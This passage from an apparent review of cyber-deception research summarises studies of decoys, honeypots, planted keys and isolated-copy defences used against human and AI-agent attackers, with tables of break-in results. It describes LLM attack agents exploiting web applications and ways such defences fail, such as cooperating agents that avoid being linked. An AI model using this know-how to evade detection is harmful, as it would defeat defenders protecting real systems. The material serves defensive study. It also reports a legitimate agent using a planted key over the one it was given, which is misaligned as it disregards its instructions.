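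The group that faced decoys and knew deception was possible made the least progress on several measures. These participants set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for those who hadn't been told about possible deception, perhaps because they were looking for it. They were also half as likely to try logging in to a decoy. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as another sign of slower progress, but it could also mean that the warning made people more suspicious. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that participants who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration.

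Unlike the rational attacker in the Cyber Deception Game, these participants knew only that there might be deception. The study therefore supports the idea that a defender can admit to using decoys as long as nobody can tell which machines are decoys, but it doesn't test what happens if the details of the deception leak.

Several of the differences barely reach statistical significance, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues omitted non-significant comparisons to save space. With so many measures, a few significant results would be likely even if decoys did nothing. The consistent direction of the results is more convincing than any single result.

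Every participant who faced decoys set off an alarm before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine. This could be the decoys' greatest benefit, but the study had no defenders to act on the alarms. It also had no group whose machines were patched against EternalBlue, so it can't show how decoys compare with fixing the flaw. Real attackers may also behave differently because they have more than a day and face consequences if caught.

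### Planted credentials and a repaired leak

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) makes the missing comparison with fixing the flaw, using AI agents as attackers. The target was a small service that held invented records. A page meant for developers mistakenly displayed the key needed to export the records.

In a first trial, Ghifiardi left this leak open and placed decoys elsewhere in the service, including a backup file with a fake key. The attacker was a language model with 9.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In both sessions with decoys, it found the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. Two sessions are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but they show that an attacker with a working route doesn't need to explore the decoys.

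The main experiment used an even smaller model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, in 20 sessions with each of three versions of the service.

| Developers' page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Displays the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Displays a planted fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

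Fixing the leak was enough to prevent every export, though with 20 sessions per version, the true export rate after the repair could still be as high as about 16%. Deception added detection, because anyone who used the planted key revealed that they had been looking for credentials. It couldn't have reduced exports further, since removing the page had already brought them to zero. The third version also fixed the leak, because its page no longer contained the real key. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much deception would help against a weakness that the defender doesn't know about.

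Ghifiardi then checked whether an alarm could trigger a response quickly enough to matter. On a cloud server, an attacker with a valid key logged in to a real honeypot program. The service refused that attacker's next export request within about 0.3 seconds of the login attempt, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

Planted credentials can also catch legitimate clients. In another test, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the developers' page, used the planted key instead, and lost its access. Honeypots and planted keys are useful as alarms because legitimate users supposedly have no reason to touch them, but this assumption becomes less reliable as more of those users are AI agents. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block in these tests.

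### Moving the attacker to an isolated copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for applications with flaws that the defender hasn't found. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code, lists the parts an attacker is likely to target, and plans decoy pages and fake credentials. The model doesn't know which flaw the application has. During an attack, a fixed program watches each client's requests. Once it is confident that a client is an attacker, it sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application that contains a fake secret.

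The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack program that uses the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX's developer released it in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it in real break-ins by late August. Both attackers targeted 40 web applications with serious known flaws, and ARTEX also targeted 20 new ones that had not been used to design the defence. A second version of the defence added stricter rules for identifying attackers and a language model that placed new decoys on the copy during the attack. The table shows how many real applications each attacker compromised.

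| Attacker | No defence | Copy with planned decoys | Copy with stricter rules and added decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, same 40 applications | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 0 |

These effects are large. The third row matters most because the researchers couldn't have adjusted the defence to those applications. Each attacker had only one counted run per application and version. Nine of ARTEX's 40 runs against the planned decoys were missing or invalid, but none of the recorded runs compromised a real application. Allowing for chance, ARTEX's true success rate against the planned decoys could still be about 12% on the applications it could break into without the defence.

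The exploits often still worked. With the planned decoys, ARTEX broke into the isolated copy of 14 of the first 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The defence therefore kept the real application safe mainly by moving the attacker to the copy, and an attack that reached its goal before the switch would have succeeded. ARTEX usually had little time for that, because the switch typically came after five or six requests, between 20 and 27 seconds into the attack.

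The decoys' contribution is less clear. In 28 of the 51 valid runs with planned decoys, ARTEX was identified because it attacked a part of the application that the planning model had marked as risky. In the other 23, it touched a decoy or a fake page. Roh and colleagues didn't test a defence that identifies attackers in the same way and then simply blocks them. Such a defence might have protected the real applications equally well.

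An isolated copy may also help by giving the attacker false information. ARTEX reported a planted secret as real on 30 of the 120 tasks with either version of the defence. In five of those reports, it had correctly labelled something else as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret.

Roh and colleagues also describe two other systems from 2026 that leave the real flaw accessible and rely on the agent choosing the bait instead. AgentTrap reduced attack success only from 95.8% to 79.2%, while no attacks succeeded on 15 applications with AgentSnare. The three systems faced different attackers and tasks, so these results don't show which design is best.

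All the flaws in the main tests had public fixes, so updating the software would have closed them, but the defence is meant for the period before an update is possible. The planning model may have learned about these flaws during training, which would have helped the defence. Even so, it identified the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. In six of the runs where it missed a flaw that ARTEX could exploit, the defence still caught ARTEX by other means.

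None of the AI agents in these experiments had trained against the defences they faced. CardiffUni's defender in the CAGE contests also looked secure until researchers trained an attacker to beat it.

### Cheap probes, fast learning and many attackers

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that recent AI-assisted attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel (reported by CyberScoop in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Many of the models in this report depend on an attack's speed and cost, but the defences don't depend on the attack being familiar.

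*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of attacks in dollars. The attacker, an agent based on OpenAI's older model o3-mini, faced 12 vulnerable machines and 8 honeypots with a budget of $1 to $5 for the language model. Checking one machine for known flaws cost 0.2 to 0.3 cents. Breaking in cost much more, about $1.40 per real machine when the agent had $5 and software to help it choose targets. That agent broke into 3.7 real machines on average, compared with 2.3 for an agent that picked its targets at random. These averages come from three runs. There was no test without honeypots, so the experiment doesn't show how many break-ins the honeypots prevented.

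In the server-control game, halving the deduction for each probe made attacking worthwhile for an attacker who wants only control. Real attackers may have a much stronger incentive if a break-in costs a dollar or two and the customer records are worth thousands. An attacker also seems to lose much less in a honeypot than the full value of a real machine, which is the loss that Ye and colleagues assume. In the experiment with o3-mini, an agent that entered a honeypot and didn't stop early wasted about 50 cents.

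Fast attackers are a particular problem for defences that rely on the attacker's information going out of date. In Ghifiardi's first trial, the agent found the key and exported the records in about a minute. Changing an address every few minutes would rarely interrupt such an attack, but changing it every few seconds puts more load on the network.

ARTEX also kept information between runs, because they all shared one database. In 147 of 176 runs, its tools returned records from other applications, and in 22 of those the records came from an earlier attack on the same flaw. Roh and colleagues say this may have distorted their results, though their main findings remained significant when the affected applications were excluded. This kind of memory also conflicts with the server-control game, in which reimaging a server resets it completely.

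Most of the games also have a single attacker, whereas Ghifiardi tested several cooperating agents. In one test, the service cut off three of five attacking agents between 39 and 59 seconds after showing them the planted key, while the other two kept their access. No agent exported any records, but this is weak evidence that the defence works, because all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist. A more capable group could have lost three members and still succeeded with the other two.

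The isolated copy depends even more on recognising which requests come from the same attacker. In the tests by Roh and colleagues, each attacker had its own entrance to the application, so its requests could always be linked. On the open internet, several agents working together could look like unrelated visitors, and the defence would have to identify each of them before any of them reached the flaw.
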